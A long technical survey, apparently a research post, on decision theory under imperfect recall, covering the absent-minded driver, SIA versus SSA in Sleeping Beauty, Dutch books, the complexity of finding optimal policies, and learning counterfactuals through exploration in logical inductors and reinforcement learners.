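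The driver's calculation is wrong because it counts the second intersection, where exiting is the better choice, twice. His beliefs already give that intersection its own weight, but when he considers that he may be at the first, he also assumes that his new p will govern the second. CDT avoids this double counting by treating the choice at the other intersection as fixed. Call the first intersection X and the second Y. The driver always reaches X, and he reaches Y with probability p.

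| | SIA weight | Value of exiting | Value of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 4 − 3p |
| Y | p | 4 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | | 4p | 4 − 2p |

Continuing at X is worth 4 − 3p because the driver then arrives at Y, where he exits with probability 1 − p for a payoff of 4 and continues with probability p for a payoff of 1. The weighted sums are equal when p = 2/3, where both are 8/3. The driver is then willing to randomise, so the policy he chose in the bar is locally optimal. No other policy is, because continuing is better for smaller p and exiting is better for larger p. The difference between the two sums is 4 − 6p, which is the derivative of 4p − 3p², as the proof implies.

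The 8/3 counts the final payoff once for each intersection the driver reaches, so it isn't his expected payoff from the trip. Dividing by the total weight of 5/3 gives Piccione and Rubinstein's figure of 8/5. This is still above 4/3 because the trips that go past X count double, and they are also the ones with a nonzero payoff.

### The earlier theorem and the dispute over it

Piccione and Rubinstein call SIA-weighted beliefs "consistent", and a policy that passes the test "modified multiself consistent". The second name comes from treating the driver at each intersection as a separate self, who assumes that the other self will follow the policy whatever he does. They prove that an optimal policy always passes the test (Proposition 3), and like Taylor they do so by differentiating expected utility. Their setting is a finite tree of decisions, while Taylor's allows the agent to return to the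 same state any number of times. She also makes the connection to Newcomb's problem and UDT explicit.

Piccione and Rubinstein weren't convinced that the theorem settled the driver's puzzle. Treating the driver's present choice as having no bearing on what he does at the other intersection is an additional assumption, and one could just as well assume that he will do the same at both. They found some appeal in each assumption but thought neither was universally valid. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the planning stage and on the road do differ, but that there is no paradox or inconsistency. The disagreement closely resembles the one between CDT and EDT. An evidential version of the theorem replaces SIA with a rival rule, the self-sampling assumption (SSA).

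The theorem depends on the assumption in Taylor's model that each state produces exactly one observation, so the observations divide the states into groups that don't overlap. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* drops the corresponding assumption about the driver and constructs a case in which the best plan is no longer optimal at the moment of action.

### A locally optimal policy can be bad

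If the payoffs are instead 1 for exiting at X, 0 for exiting at Y and 2 for continuing past both, the driver should always continue and collect 2. But "always exit" is still locally optimal, with a value of 1. A driver with that policy is certain to be at X, where exiting gives him 1. If he continued, he would reach Y, where he would follow his policy and exit for 0.

Always continuing is also locally optimal, and so is continuing with probability p = 1/4. The expected utility is now 1 − p + 2p². At p = 1/4 the weighted values of exiting and continuing are both 1, so the driver is indifferent between them, but the policy's expected utility is only 7/8, the lowest for any value of p. It passes the test because no small change has a first-order benefit, which is true at this minimum as well as at a maximum. There is no limit to how bad a locally optimal policy can be. If continuing past both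 intersections paid 1,000,000 instead of 2, "always exit" would still pass, because changing the action on a single visit to X would still lead to 0.

Taylor compares this to games in which all the players want the same outcome but can get stuck in a poor equilibrium because no player can improve the outcome alone. On her account, UDT in these environments amounts to CDT with SIA weights plus some method of ensuring that the policy is the best overall. Without such a method, the driver at X in the example above gets half of what he could have had, even though he has correct beliefs about where he is and what his action would cause.

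The same failure can occur without absent-mindedness. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, the player makes two choices and has forgotten the first when making the second. The choices pay well only if they match, and one matching pair pays more than the other. If the player expects to aim for the lower-paying pair on the second choice, it makes sense to aim for it on the first too.

### How hard the optima are to compute

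Taylor considered UDT philosophically satisfying but not a very direct algorithm, and hoped that the local condition might lead to an efficient one in some cases. Computer scientists studying single-player games with imperfect recall have since worked out much of what is possible. These games are finite decision trees in which the player may forget earlier observations and actions, so they cover memoryless environments with a bounded number of rounds.

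The *ex ante* expected utility in such a game is a polynomial in the policy's probabilities, as 4p − 3p² is for the driver. Tewolde and colleagues show that, conversely, one can turn any polynomial in such probabilities into a game whose expected utility is that polynomial. Finding the best policy is therefore as hard as maximising an arbitrary polynomial over probabilities. They also prove that the locally optimal policies are exactly the polynomial's Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points, which are the points that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a maximum under constraints.

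*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collects the known results on how hard each kind of policy is to find. The middle case is a policy that can't be improved by changing what it does at a single observation every time that observation occurs. Every *ex ante* optimal policy meets this condition, and every policy that meets it is locally optimal. "Always exit" in the example above fails it, because switching to "always continue" at both intersections raises the payoff from 1 to 2.

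| Policy to find | With a very small error | With a moderate error |
|---|---|---|
| *Ex ante* optimal | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| No better change at any one observation | PLS-complete | Polynomial time |
| Locally optimal | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |

A very small error may have to shrink exponentially as the game grows, while a moderate one shrinks only polynomially. The upper bounds in the middle row assume a fixed limit on the number of actions at each observation. For the *ex ante* optimum, the problem is to decide whether any policy reaches a given expected utility. NP-complete problems have no known efficient algorithm, and most researchers believe none exists. Problems in PLS and CLS always have a solution, and step-by-step improvement will eventually find one, though it may take exponentially many steps. PLS covers searches through separate options, and CLS covers searches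 over continuous quantities such as probabilities. Finding a locally optimal policy is probably easier than solving an NP-complete problem, and it is easy if a moderate error is allowed. If the player never forgets anything, one can find the *ex ante* optimum itself in polynomial time.

The problem is NP-hard even without absent-mindedness, which means forgetting that one has been in the same situation before. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) note this in *Simplifying imperfect recall games* and look for exceptions. One known exception is A-loss recall, in which everything the player forgets can be traced to forgetting its own actions. The three authors convert some other games into equivalent games of this type by changing the order in which the player acts, which enlarges the class that an efficient algorithm can solve. But the equivalent game may be exponentially larger than the original.

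*Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) applies existing tools for polynomials to the search for global optima. The driver's problem shows the principle:

4/3 − (4p − 3p²) = 3(p − 2/3)².

The right-hand side is a multiple of a square and so never negative, which proves that no policy is worth more than 4/3. Sum-of-squares methods search for proofs like this one for polynomials in many variables. The driver's original problem is also easy because 4p − 3p² is concave: its graph curves downwards everywhere, so any local optimum is a global one. With the payoffs 1, 0 and 2, the graph curves upwards. According to *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025), even checking for concavity is hard in games with imperfect recall.

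For larger problems, *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how algorithms do in practice, using 61 generated problems, some with millions of decision points. In one group, which is close to Newcomb's problem, a tester runs an agent in simulations that it can't tell apart from reality, and deploys it only if it behaves well in all of them. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees a global optimum when it finishes, finished on only 28% of the problems. Ordinary gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction that raises expected utility fastest, converged to a local optimum on 72%. A version of regret matching, which favours actions in proportion to how much better they would have done than the current policy, converged on 90% and usually found policies at least as good.

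In the main results, the local methods found a global optimum on every problem that Gurobi finished, usually in a small fraction of the time, but these were the smaller problems. On one randomly generated problem, Gurobi found a policy with a value of 1.00 before it ran out of time, while the local methods typically stopped at between 0.92 and 0.95. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which both gradient ascent and regret matching end up at a local optimum arbitrarily far below the best policy.

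### Known worlds and identifiable copies

Taylor's model is nearly the same as what computer scientists call a memoryless partially observable Markov decision process. Earlier work on that model usually asked what policy an agent would approach in the long run if it had to learn how the environment behaves. Taylor's agent knows t, m and u from the start, so it can compute Q for an action it never takes, which an agent that had to learn from experience could not do.

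The model also requires someone to identify the agent's occurrences. Taylor notes that writing Newcomb's problem as a memoryless Cartesian environment requires labeling the predictor's simulation as a copy of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein had the same difficulty with their graphs, where someone had to find every place the agent's algorithm appeared. If the predictor reasons about the agent without running it, there is no copy to label. Taylor also saw no clear way to extend the analysis to problems in which the agent can simulate the predictor.

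## 2015 to 2024: which occurrences an agent should count as itself

Taylor's theorem pairs CDT with SIA. An EDT agent already treats its choice as evidence about what its other occurrences do, so it needs a rule other than SIA for working out where it might be.

The usual test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her on Monday only. On tails they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has no memory of Monday. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? Under SIA, the one heads awakening and the two tails awakenings are equally likely, so heads has probability 1/3. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) keeps the probability of each history and divides it among her occurrences within that history, so heads stays at 1/2 and each tails awakening gets 1/4. Philosophers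 call supporters of the two answers thirders and halfers.

SSA also needs a reference class, which is the set of occurrences that share a history's probability. Suppose the experimenters tell Beauty that it is Monday. If her class contains all her awakenings, this rules out Tuesday, which had probability 1/4, and the probability of heads rises to 2/3. The minimal class contains only occurrences with exactly her present observation. Under this class the probability of heads stays at 1/2, because each history has one awakening at which she hears that it is Monday. With the minimal class, an observation changes the probabilities only by ruling out histories in which it never occurs.

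### EDT with the minimal class

Caspar Oesterheld argued in a comment on Taylor's post that EDT with the minimal class also endorses every *ex ante* optimal policy. Let o be the agent's observation, and let π′ be the policy that takes action a on o and otherwise agrees with π. A history h has utility U(h) and contains n(h) occurrences of o.

1. SSA gives each occurrence of o in h the probability P(h | π′) / [P(o | π′) × n(h)], where P(o | π′) is the probability that o comes up at least once.
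2. The EDT agent assumes that all n(h) occurrences take action a, so each of them has the same value, U(h). Adding them up multiplies by n(h), which cancels the division in step 1 and leaves P(h | π′) × U(h) / P(o | π′).
3. What the agent would do on seeing o cannot affect whether it ever sees o, so P(o | π′) is the same for every a and makes no difference to the ranking.
4. Histories without o contribute the same amount whatever a is. Adding them back shows that the agent ranks actions by *ex ante* expected utility.

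In the discussion under the post *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Oesterheld works through the absent-minded driver. The history in which the driver passes the first exit and takes the second has probability p(1 − p) and contains two occurrences. Each occurrence gets probability p(1 − p)/2 and is worth 4, so together they contribute 4p(1 − p). The motel contributes p², so the total is 4p − 3p², the same quantity the driver maximised in the bar.

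This EDT driver also avoids the trap in the version with payoffs of 1, 0 and 2. He assumes that if he continues at one intersection he continues at both, so he never settles for "always exit". Tewolde and colleagues call the belief rule generalised double halving. An EDT agent who uses it endorses the policies that cannot be improved by changing what the agent does at a single observation.

Wei Dai, whose 2009 post led to UDT, saw no point in splitting each history's probability and then adding the pieces together again. He called discarding the histories that don't contain the current observation "at best useless busywork", and thought that at worst it stops occurrences with different observations from coordinating. Oesterheld's formula also blocks such coordination by holding fixed what the agent does on every other observation, so the agent can still get stuck with the lower-paying pair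 in Piccione and Rubinstein's game of two matching choices. Dai thought that if the agent kept all the histories and had realistic beliefs about its other choices, the result would be close to his original UDT. He ranked the three approaches by how well they coordinate: CDT with SIA can't coordinate even occurrences with the same observation, EDT with SSA can coordinate those, and UDT can probably coordinate across observations as well.

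Oesterheld agreed that the lack of coordination was a defect but saw no good way for EDT to fix it. An agent may prefer one policy after one observation and a different policy after another, so consistent preferences over whole policies require the *ex ante* view. He thought the splitting was mathematical nonsense, and that its only purpose was to produce a version of EDT with beliefs about its own location.

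### Conitzer's Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock constructed one against halfers in 2004. On Sunday, a bookie sells Beauty a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 on tails. At each awakening, he sells her a bet that costs 10 and pays 20 on heads. A halfer who follows CDT finds both bets fair, and a small bonus would make her accept them. She then loses 5 either way, because on heads she loses 15 and gains 10, and on tails she gains 15 and loses 10 twice. A halfer who follows EDT refuses the second bet, because accepting it now means accepting it twice on tails, which gives an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5.

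Rachael Briggs proved in 2010 that thirders who follow CDT and halfers who follow EDT are not vulnerable to Dutch books. A CDT thirder multiplies the probability of a history by the number of awakenings in it, while an EDT halfer multiplies the stakes by that number, so they accept the same bets. An EDT thirder does both, and Briggs constructs a Dutch book against her. Her Sunday bet wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails. The bet at each awakening loses 20 on heads and wins 5 on tails, and she values it at (2/3) × 10 − (1/3) × 20 = 0. If each bet carries a small bonus, she accepts them all and loses about 5 whichever way the coin lands.

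Briggs's proof assumes that all awakenings look alike. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, drops that assumption. Beauty now wakes on both days, each time without memory of any earlier awakening. One coin makes Monday's room white or black. A second coin makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. On Sunday the bookie sells her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room is not grey. The four histories are equally likely, and these are her net gains if she accepts everything:

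| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 22 | −20 | −20 | 22 |
| Monday | −24 | 9 | 9 | −24 |
| Tuesday | no bet | 9 | 9 | no bet |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The Sunday bet is worth 1 in expectation, so everyone takes it. If Beauty then wakes in a white room, three histories remain, each with exactly one white awakening, so halfers and thirders agree that each has probability 1/3. A CDT agent expects a payout of (2/3) × 33 = 22 from a bet that costs 24, so she refuses. For an EDT agent, black rooms present the same choice with the colours swapped, so if she accepts here, she would surely accept there too. This doubles her gain in the two histories that contain both rooms. She values the bet at (2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = 4 and accepts. By symmetry, she also accepts in black rooms.

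Judged on Sunday, always accepting the room bet has an expected loss of 3. Beauty gets this wrong because she counts the effects of her choice on black rooms but has already ruled out the history black then grey, the only one in which accepting in a black room loses money. According to Conitzer, EDT overcounts by including the effects of every similar choice, and halfing undercounts histories with several indistinguishable awakenings. The errors cancel if the similar awakenings are exactly the indistinguishable ones. White and black awakenings are similar but distinguishable, so only EDT's error remains.

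Beauty could avoid the loss by refusing to treat her choice in a white room as evidence about black rooms, which is what Oesterheld's derivation assumes. Conitzer thinks this is unreasonable, because if we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too. One could stipulate that different parts of Beauty's brain decide in white and black rooms, but one could equally stipulate that colour has no influence on her decisions, and one case in which the Dutch book works is enough. It also works if she is only 99% sure that she would choose the same way in both colours of room.

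Oesterheld accepts that his result fails once such dependences count. He suggests that an agent identify with everything perfectly correlated with it, whatever it observes. Suppose we put white and black awakenings in one class and leave grey ones out. The history "white, then grey" then contains one awakening from the class, and the other two histories contain two each. On seeing white, Beauty therefore gives the first history probability 1/2 and each of the others 1/4. The bet is now worth 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 24 = −3, so she refuses it. Conitzer considered a class of this kind but found it hard to justify leaving out the grey rooms except by pointing to where the bookie offers bets, and hard to accept that Beauty's beliefs should depend on that.

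Conitzer also makes the argument without memory loss, replacing Beauty with two psychological twins who share a bank account, one waking in white rooms and the other in black. With the same numbers, both twins accept the bets, though he grants that a sure loss for a group is weaker evidence of irrationality than a sure loss for one person.

*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) constructs a Dutch book for a generalised Sleeping Beauty case and attributes this to CDT giving weight to outcomes the agent knows are impossible. The driver who sticks to "always exit" makes the same kind of mistake, because he fears continuing once and then exiting, which no driver with a deterministic policy can do. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfing and answers Hitchcock by arguing that CDT is the wrong theory for the problem. Dutch books therefore can't settle which beliefs are right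 unless one has already chosen a decision theory.

### Predictors that run no copy

Cooper and colleagues ask whether CDT can still reach the *ex ante* optimal policy when the predictor never runs the agent, if the agent gives some probability to being inside the prediction. They reason that perhaps only a thing's behaviour should matter to whether an agent identifies with it. If a prediction is certain to match what the agent does, the agent might as well treat the prediction as a copy of itself.

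Their model replaces copies with "dependants", parts of the environment that act according to their own policies. A dependence function F gives a dependant's policy for each policy the agent might have. An exact copy is the special case F(π) = π. The main model has no observations, partly because a reference class based on them can leave out something relevant. For example, twins in a prisoner's dilemma may reason identically but see shoes of different colours, so a class that requires identical observations would exclude the other twin.

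The simplest construction imagines that a dependant samples the agent's action several times, independently, and applies a fixed rule to the results. Each sample then counts as an occurrence, and the theorem about CDT and SIA applies. Suppose Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who makes her choice twice without remembering the first time and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate each time with probability

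F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave exactly this way if she sampled Dorothea's action three times and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Two choices with three samples each make six imagined Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being in one of the samples. With Cooper and colleagues' payoffs, her *ex ante* expected utility is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², which is highest at p ≈ 0.88. That policy passes the CDT test, but as in Taylor's setting, so do worse ones, including p = 0 and p ≈ 0.36, the latter being the worst policy available.

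Such a model exists exactly when F is a polynomial in the action probabilities (here p and 1 − p) that one can write without negative coefficients. A square root doesn't qualify. For other cases, Cooper and colleagues propose "Generalised Generalised Thirding", which looks only at how a dependant responds to small changes in the agent's policy. Each dependant gets a weight ρ and a response τ(a) for each action a. If the agent moves its policy π a small step ε towards always taking action a, these must satisfy, to first order in ε,

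new F = F(π) + ερ[τ(a) − F(π)].

The agent's probability of being a given dependant is proportional to ρ times the expected number of times the dependant acts. If the agent is that dependant and chooses a, it expects the dependant to act according to τ(a).

A Newcomb predictor who is right 75% of the time fills the opaque box with probability 0.25 + 0.5p if the agent takes one box with probability p. One can model this by setting ρ = 1 and letting τ fill the box with probability 0.75 for one-boxing and 0.25 for two-boxing. The agent then assigns equal probability to being the prediction and being the real chooser, and one-boxing is better by 0.5 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $249,500.

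But other weights give the same result. If we model the same predictor as simulating the agent half the time, the agent's probability of being in a simulation is 1/3 rather than 1/2, and it still takes one box. It is hard to see what fact about the agent's location these probabilities could represent. They look more like numbers chosen to make CDT give the desired answer.

Cooper and colleagues prove that if every F is differentiable, CDT can endorse every *ex ante* optimal policy with these beliefs. They also assume that a dependant randomises afresh each time it acts, and show that the result can fail otherwise. They use EDT's notion of what is best *ex ante*, which can differ from CDT's. For example, if the predictor relied on the agent's genes, a CDT agent making plans at any time after birth would still plan to take both boxes.

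In Cooper and colleagues' counterexample, the predictor poisons a bottle of wine if there is any chance that the agent will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking 0, and drinking poison −100. The only *ex ante* optimal policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects to follow this policy knows that the wine is safe. If it is the real agent, drinking would gain it 1. If it is the prediction, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink anyway. So a CDT agent wants to drink. Cooper and colleagues prove that no theory of self-locating belief avoids this result if it assigns some probability to being the real agent and none to situations that never arise. In this example, F jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as p exceeds zero, and no predictor could achieve that by sampling the agent a fixed number of times. The predictor would have to establish that the agent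 never drinks, perhaps by proving it from the agent's code.

### Whom the agent could have been

UDT avoids self-locating beliefs by judging policies from an earlier standpoint, but this requires deciding how much the agent knows at that standpoint. Suppose a hitchhiker is stranded in the desert, and a driver who can read his intentions will take him to town if he is going to pay on arrival, and 1% of the time if he isn't. Among hitchhikers who reach town, those whose policy is not to pay do better on average, but paying is the better policy if the average includes those left in the desert. A hitchhiker in town knows he isn't one of those left behind, which raises the question of whether they should still count in his decision.

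*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) argues that they shouldn't, at least for an agent that never committed beforehand. To avoid Briggs's Dutch book, it recommends that Beauty commit on Sunday, if she can, to taking only the first bet. If she wakes without having committed, she has reason to think tails likelier and should take the second bet. The history in which the coin fell the other way doesn't exist, so she has no reason to decide as though it might exist.

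The post also has a case in which the minimal class does badly by the *ex ante* standard. Ten people sit in separate cubicles. If a fair coin lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. Everyone in a red jacket may accept a deal that pays $(1 + C) on heads and costs $1 on tails. Before the jackets go on, accepting is worth 0.5 × 0.1 × (1 + C) − 0.5 to each person, which is negative if C is below 9. An EDT agent with the minimal class learns nothing from her own jacket, since someone was going to get one, so she keeps her probability of heads at 1/2. If she cares about all ten people equally and is sure they will choose as she does, she calculates 0.5 × (1 + C) − 0.5 × 10 and gets the right answer. If she cares only about her own money, she calculates 0.5 × (1 + C) − 0.5 and accepts for any positive C, because she ignores the chance that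 she would have been one of the nine people without a jacket.

*SUDT*, a proposal for applying updateless reasoning to such cases, describes a powerful being who asks someone to guess a coin toss, with humanity's survival at stake. The being asks somebody however the coin lands, so if everyone would give the same answer, humanity survives with probability 1/2, whether that answer is "heads" or "tails". But to the person asked, being asked seems to favour heads by 1,000 to 1, because their chance of being chosen was 1 in 1,000 on heads and 1 in 1,000,000 on tails. To see that the two answers do equally well, the person has to include histories in which someone else is asked.

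In comments on the 2024 post, Dai asked where the widening of the standpoint should stop. Someone might resolve today that, if they ever conclude that updatelessness is correct, they will adopt it starting from today's beliefs. On reaching that conclusion, they could reflect that at fifteen they would have made the same resolution, starting from a fifteen-year-old's beliefs, had they known about updatelessness. Dai asked why they shouldn't correct that historical accident too. He added that people, unlike formal agents, don't run a fixed decision theory that could tell them which starting point to use, and that he didn't know what philosophy would eventually say about it. The post's author agreed with this last point but saw no conflict with the post's argument. In the author's view, a hypothetical predecessor choosing "before knowing who I am" would see a mistake, but the author isn't deciding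 from that perspective.

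## 2016 to 2021: learning counterfactuals by random exploration

An agent that repeatedly faces similar decisions has a record of what it did each time and what it got. Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, proposed learning counterfactuals from such a record. ("Garrabrant inductor" is another name for a logical inductor.) He considers a sequence of agents that each take one action. Every trader receives a possible action as input before placing its orders, so the market produces separate prices for each action, and the agent takes the action whose prices give the highest expected utility. The next agent works out what its predecessor did, and the traders win or lose money only on the orders they placed for that action.

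This avoids the 0/0, because there are prices for taking the $10 even if the agent is certain to take the $5. But nothing keeps those prices accurate, because a trader loses nothing, no matter how wrong it is about the $10, if the earlier agents all took the $5. Benson-Tilsen expected the scheme to suffer from spurious counterfactuals and offered it only as a natural baseline.

### Bets that are always void

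In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, lead author on "Logical Induction", showed how badly an agent can choose when it relies on an ordinary logical inductor. On day n, his agent Aₙ takes either 5 or 10 and receives a payoff of Aₙ/10, which is 0.5 or 1. The agent compares the inductor's expected payoffs conditional on each action, and takes 5 if the figure for 5 is higher and 10 otherwise.

The prices behind these figures come from conditional bets, which have no effect if the condition turns out to be false. To bet on Y given X at a price of q using ordinary shares, a trader buys one share of "X and Y" and sells q shares of X. If q is the market's conditional price, the sale pays for the purchase, so the bet costs nothing up front. If X is false, all the shares are worthless and nobody owes anything. If X is true, the trader gains 1 − q if Y is true and loses q if Y is false.

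Garrabrant's market starts with one trader that has most of the money. Every day this trader bets heavily enough to hold the expected payoff at about 0.5 conditional on taking 5 and about 0 conditional on taking 10, so the agent takes 5. The trader loses nothing on its bets about 5, which were correct, and its wrong bets about 10 are void because the agent didn't take 10. It still has its money the next day and does the same. A poorer trader that correctly predicts the payoff from taking 10 can't move the price far and never gets richer, because its bets on 10 are void too, so the agent takes 5 forever.

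No trader exploits this market, so it meets the definition of a logical inductor. The construction is a worst case, so it shows that the definition allows this failure but not that a typical inductor would fail this way. The example is also easier than the problems it represents, because the payoff of 10 follows directly from the agent's code and the payoff rule. An inductor that fully respected proved implications would predict that payoff correctly. Learning from experience matters when the agent can't prove the payoffs in the time it has.

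### Making the agent take the other action

Under random exploration, the agent takes each action with a small probability ε, so bets that would otherwise be void are sometimes settled. In Garrabrant's version, the agent uses market prices instead of a random source to decide when to explore. Before it compares payoffs, it takes 5 if the price of "Aₙ = 5" is below ε, and takes 10 if the price of "Aₙ = 10" is below ε. Suppose it nearly always takes 5. If the price of "Aₙ = 10" were usually below ε, the agent would usually take 10, and traders would profit by buying. If the price stayed well above ε, the agent would never take 10, and traders would profit by selling. So the price stays near ε, and the agent takes 10 on about a fraction ε of days, in a pattern that no efficient trader can predict.

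The rich trader now loses money each time the agent explores. Its money eventually runs out, the expected payoff of taking 10 rises to 1, and the agent takes 10 on all but about a fraction ε of days. The rule resembles the chicken rule, except that this agent has to carry out its threat, which an agent with a sound proof system never has to do. Making the market assign every action a probability of at least ε would not be enough, because bets on an action remain void until the agent takes it.

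If ε shrinks towards zero at a rate that is quick to compute, the failure can return on a sparse set of days. On those days, a second trader can hold the price of "Aₙ = 10" just above ε, so that the agent never explores. The trader loses about ε on each share it buys, but if the days are far enough apart, its total loss is finite and it can afford to continue. An agent can still explore on a vanishing fraction of days overall, but to avoid this failure it has to explore infinitely often on every set of days that is quick to compute.

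Economists have the same problem with decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed. Experts bet on what would follow from each action, the decision maker chooses an action, and bets on the others are void. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) gives the example of a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market currently gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance. An expert who thinks the right figures are 70% and 80% earns nothing by being honest, because the manager will hire B, whose figure is already right. If the expert instead pushes B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A, and the expert is paid for improving the forecast about A.

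Chen and colleagues prove that a payment rule can make honesty the expert's only best strategy if and only if the decision maker gives every action a positive probability. One such rule divides each payment by the probability of the action taken. If the manager hires A only 1% of the time, the payment for a forecast about A is multiplied by 100 when she does, so in expectation forecasts about A count as much as forecasts about B. But the most she might have to pay grows without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero.

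Competition between forecasters can replace the randomising. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes scoring each forecaster on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, while the decision maker believes the most favourable forecast for each action. If one forecaster underrates the best action, another can gain by reporting honestly, because the decision maker then takes that action and the first forecaster's error raises the second's score. Hudson's main theorems assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities for every action, but an agent learning from its own record does not know them.

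### Exploration can be fatal

Garrabrant's first complaint about exploration was that one bad action may be disastrous, and an agent that makes many decisions will take many bad actions. With ε = 0.01, an agent that makes 10,000 decisions explores about 100 times. If each exploratory act has a 1% chance of killing it, its chance of surviving is about 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Exploring more and more rarely only postpones the problem, because an agent that explores infinitely many times, at the same 1% risk each time, is certain to die eventually.

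A small simulation in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the benefits and drawbacks of caution. An agent repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm is also a trap that sometimes loses the agent 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky and the agent knew this, always choosing the arm that looked best led to a catastrophe rate of 4%. The rate was 7.5% for an agent that explored by Thompson sampling, which picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its probability and acts as though it were true.

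False beliefs did far more damage than exploration. Agents that thought only 1% of worlds were risky had catastrophe rates of about 65% with either method. An infra-Bayesian agent, which does not assign a probability to the world being risky and judges its options by the worse case, also kept the rate at 4%. But when only 1% of worlds were risky, it avoided an arm that was nearly always harmless, so its typical shortfall from the best possible policy was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the ordinary agent with correct beliefs.

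### Predictors that can't foresee exploration

Garrabrant thought a second problem was more serious. An agent that explores can take an action because it expects the highest payoff from it or because the exploration rule requires it, and one case may be easier to predict than the other. Suppose the agent repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar ability that tries to do whatever it predicts the agent will do. At first both cooperate and get 2 each. When the agent occasionally defects at random, the opponent fails to predict it and cooperates, so the agent gets 3. The agent learns that defecting gives a higher payoff. Once it defects regularly, the opponent predicts this and defects too, and each gets 1.

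Garrabrant also gave a version with numbers. The agent again takes 5 or 10, but its payoff is now

(A + 100 × P(A = 5)) / 1,000,

where P(A = 5) is the market's price for the agent taking 5. This is close to Newcomb's problem with a predictor that knows exactly as much as the agent does. An agent that everyone expects to take 5, and that does, gets about 0.105. One that everyone expects to take 10 gets about 0.010. With ε = 0.01, the agent's experience is as follows:

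| Market's probability that the agent takes 5 | Payoff for taking 5 | Payoff for taking 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| 1% | 0.006 | 0.011 |

If the agent mostly takes 5, it sees that it earns more on the rare occasions when it takes 10, and it switches. Once it mostly takes 10, it earns less on the rare occasions when it takes 5, so it never switches back. In both rows, 10 is better by 0.005, because the market's posted price doesn't depend on whether the agent is about to explore. The agent therefore ends up with about a tenth of what it could have had.

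This agent compares conditional expectations, as EDT does, and EDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem. What turns it into a two-boxer is the source of its evidence. It learns about the less usual action only from days on which its choice had nothing to do with the prediction. Those days amount to the randomised trial from which, according to MacDermott and colleagues, a CDT agent could get its probabilities, so it isn't surprising that the agent learns CDT's answer. If the predictor could foresee the exploratory acts, taking 5 would pay better and the agent would learn to do so. (Garrabrant's second obstacle, being updateless about the results of computations, arises even with such a predictor.)

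### Reinforcement learners in Newcomb's problem

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, usually assumes that the environment responds only to what the agent does. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption. In its "Newcomblike decision processes", the rewards and the chances of moving between states may depend on the agent's policy as well as on its current state and action. The paper's example is a self-driving car that drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random. Careful driving does well in the comparison because other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is. But once they know that this type of car is always careful, they start cutting it off.

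The agents in the study keep a Q-value for each action in each state, which estimates the future reward from taking that action, and update it as rewards come in. An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, except for a fraction ε of the time, when it chooses at random. A softmax agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/temperature), so it chooses almost at random when the temperature is high and nearly always takes the action with the highest Q-value when it is low. Both ε and the temperature normally fall towards zero over time.

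In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the policy but not the particular action. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the opaque box contains 10 with probability p, and the other box always contains 5. One-boxing is then worth 10p on average and two-boxing 10p + 5. The policy as a whole is worth

p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest, at 10, if the agent always takes one box. Yet whatever p is, the agent's records show two-boxing earning 5 more.

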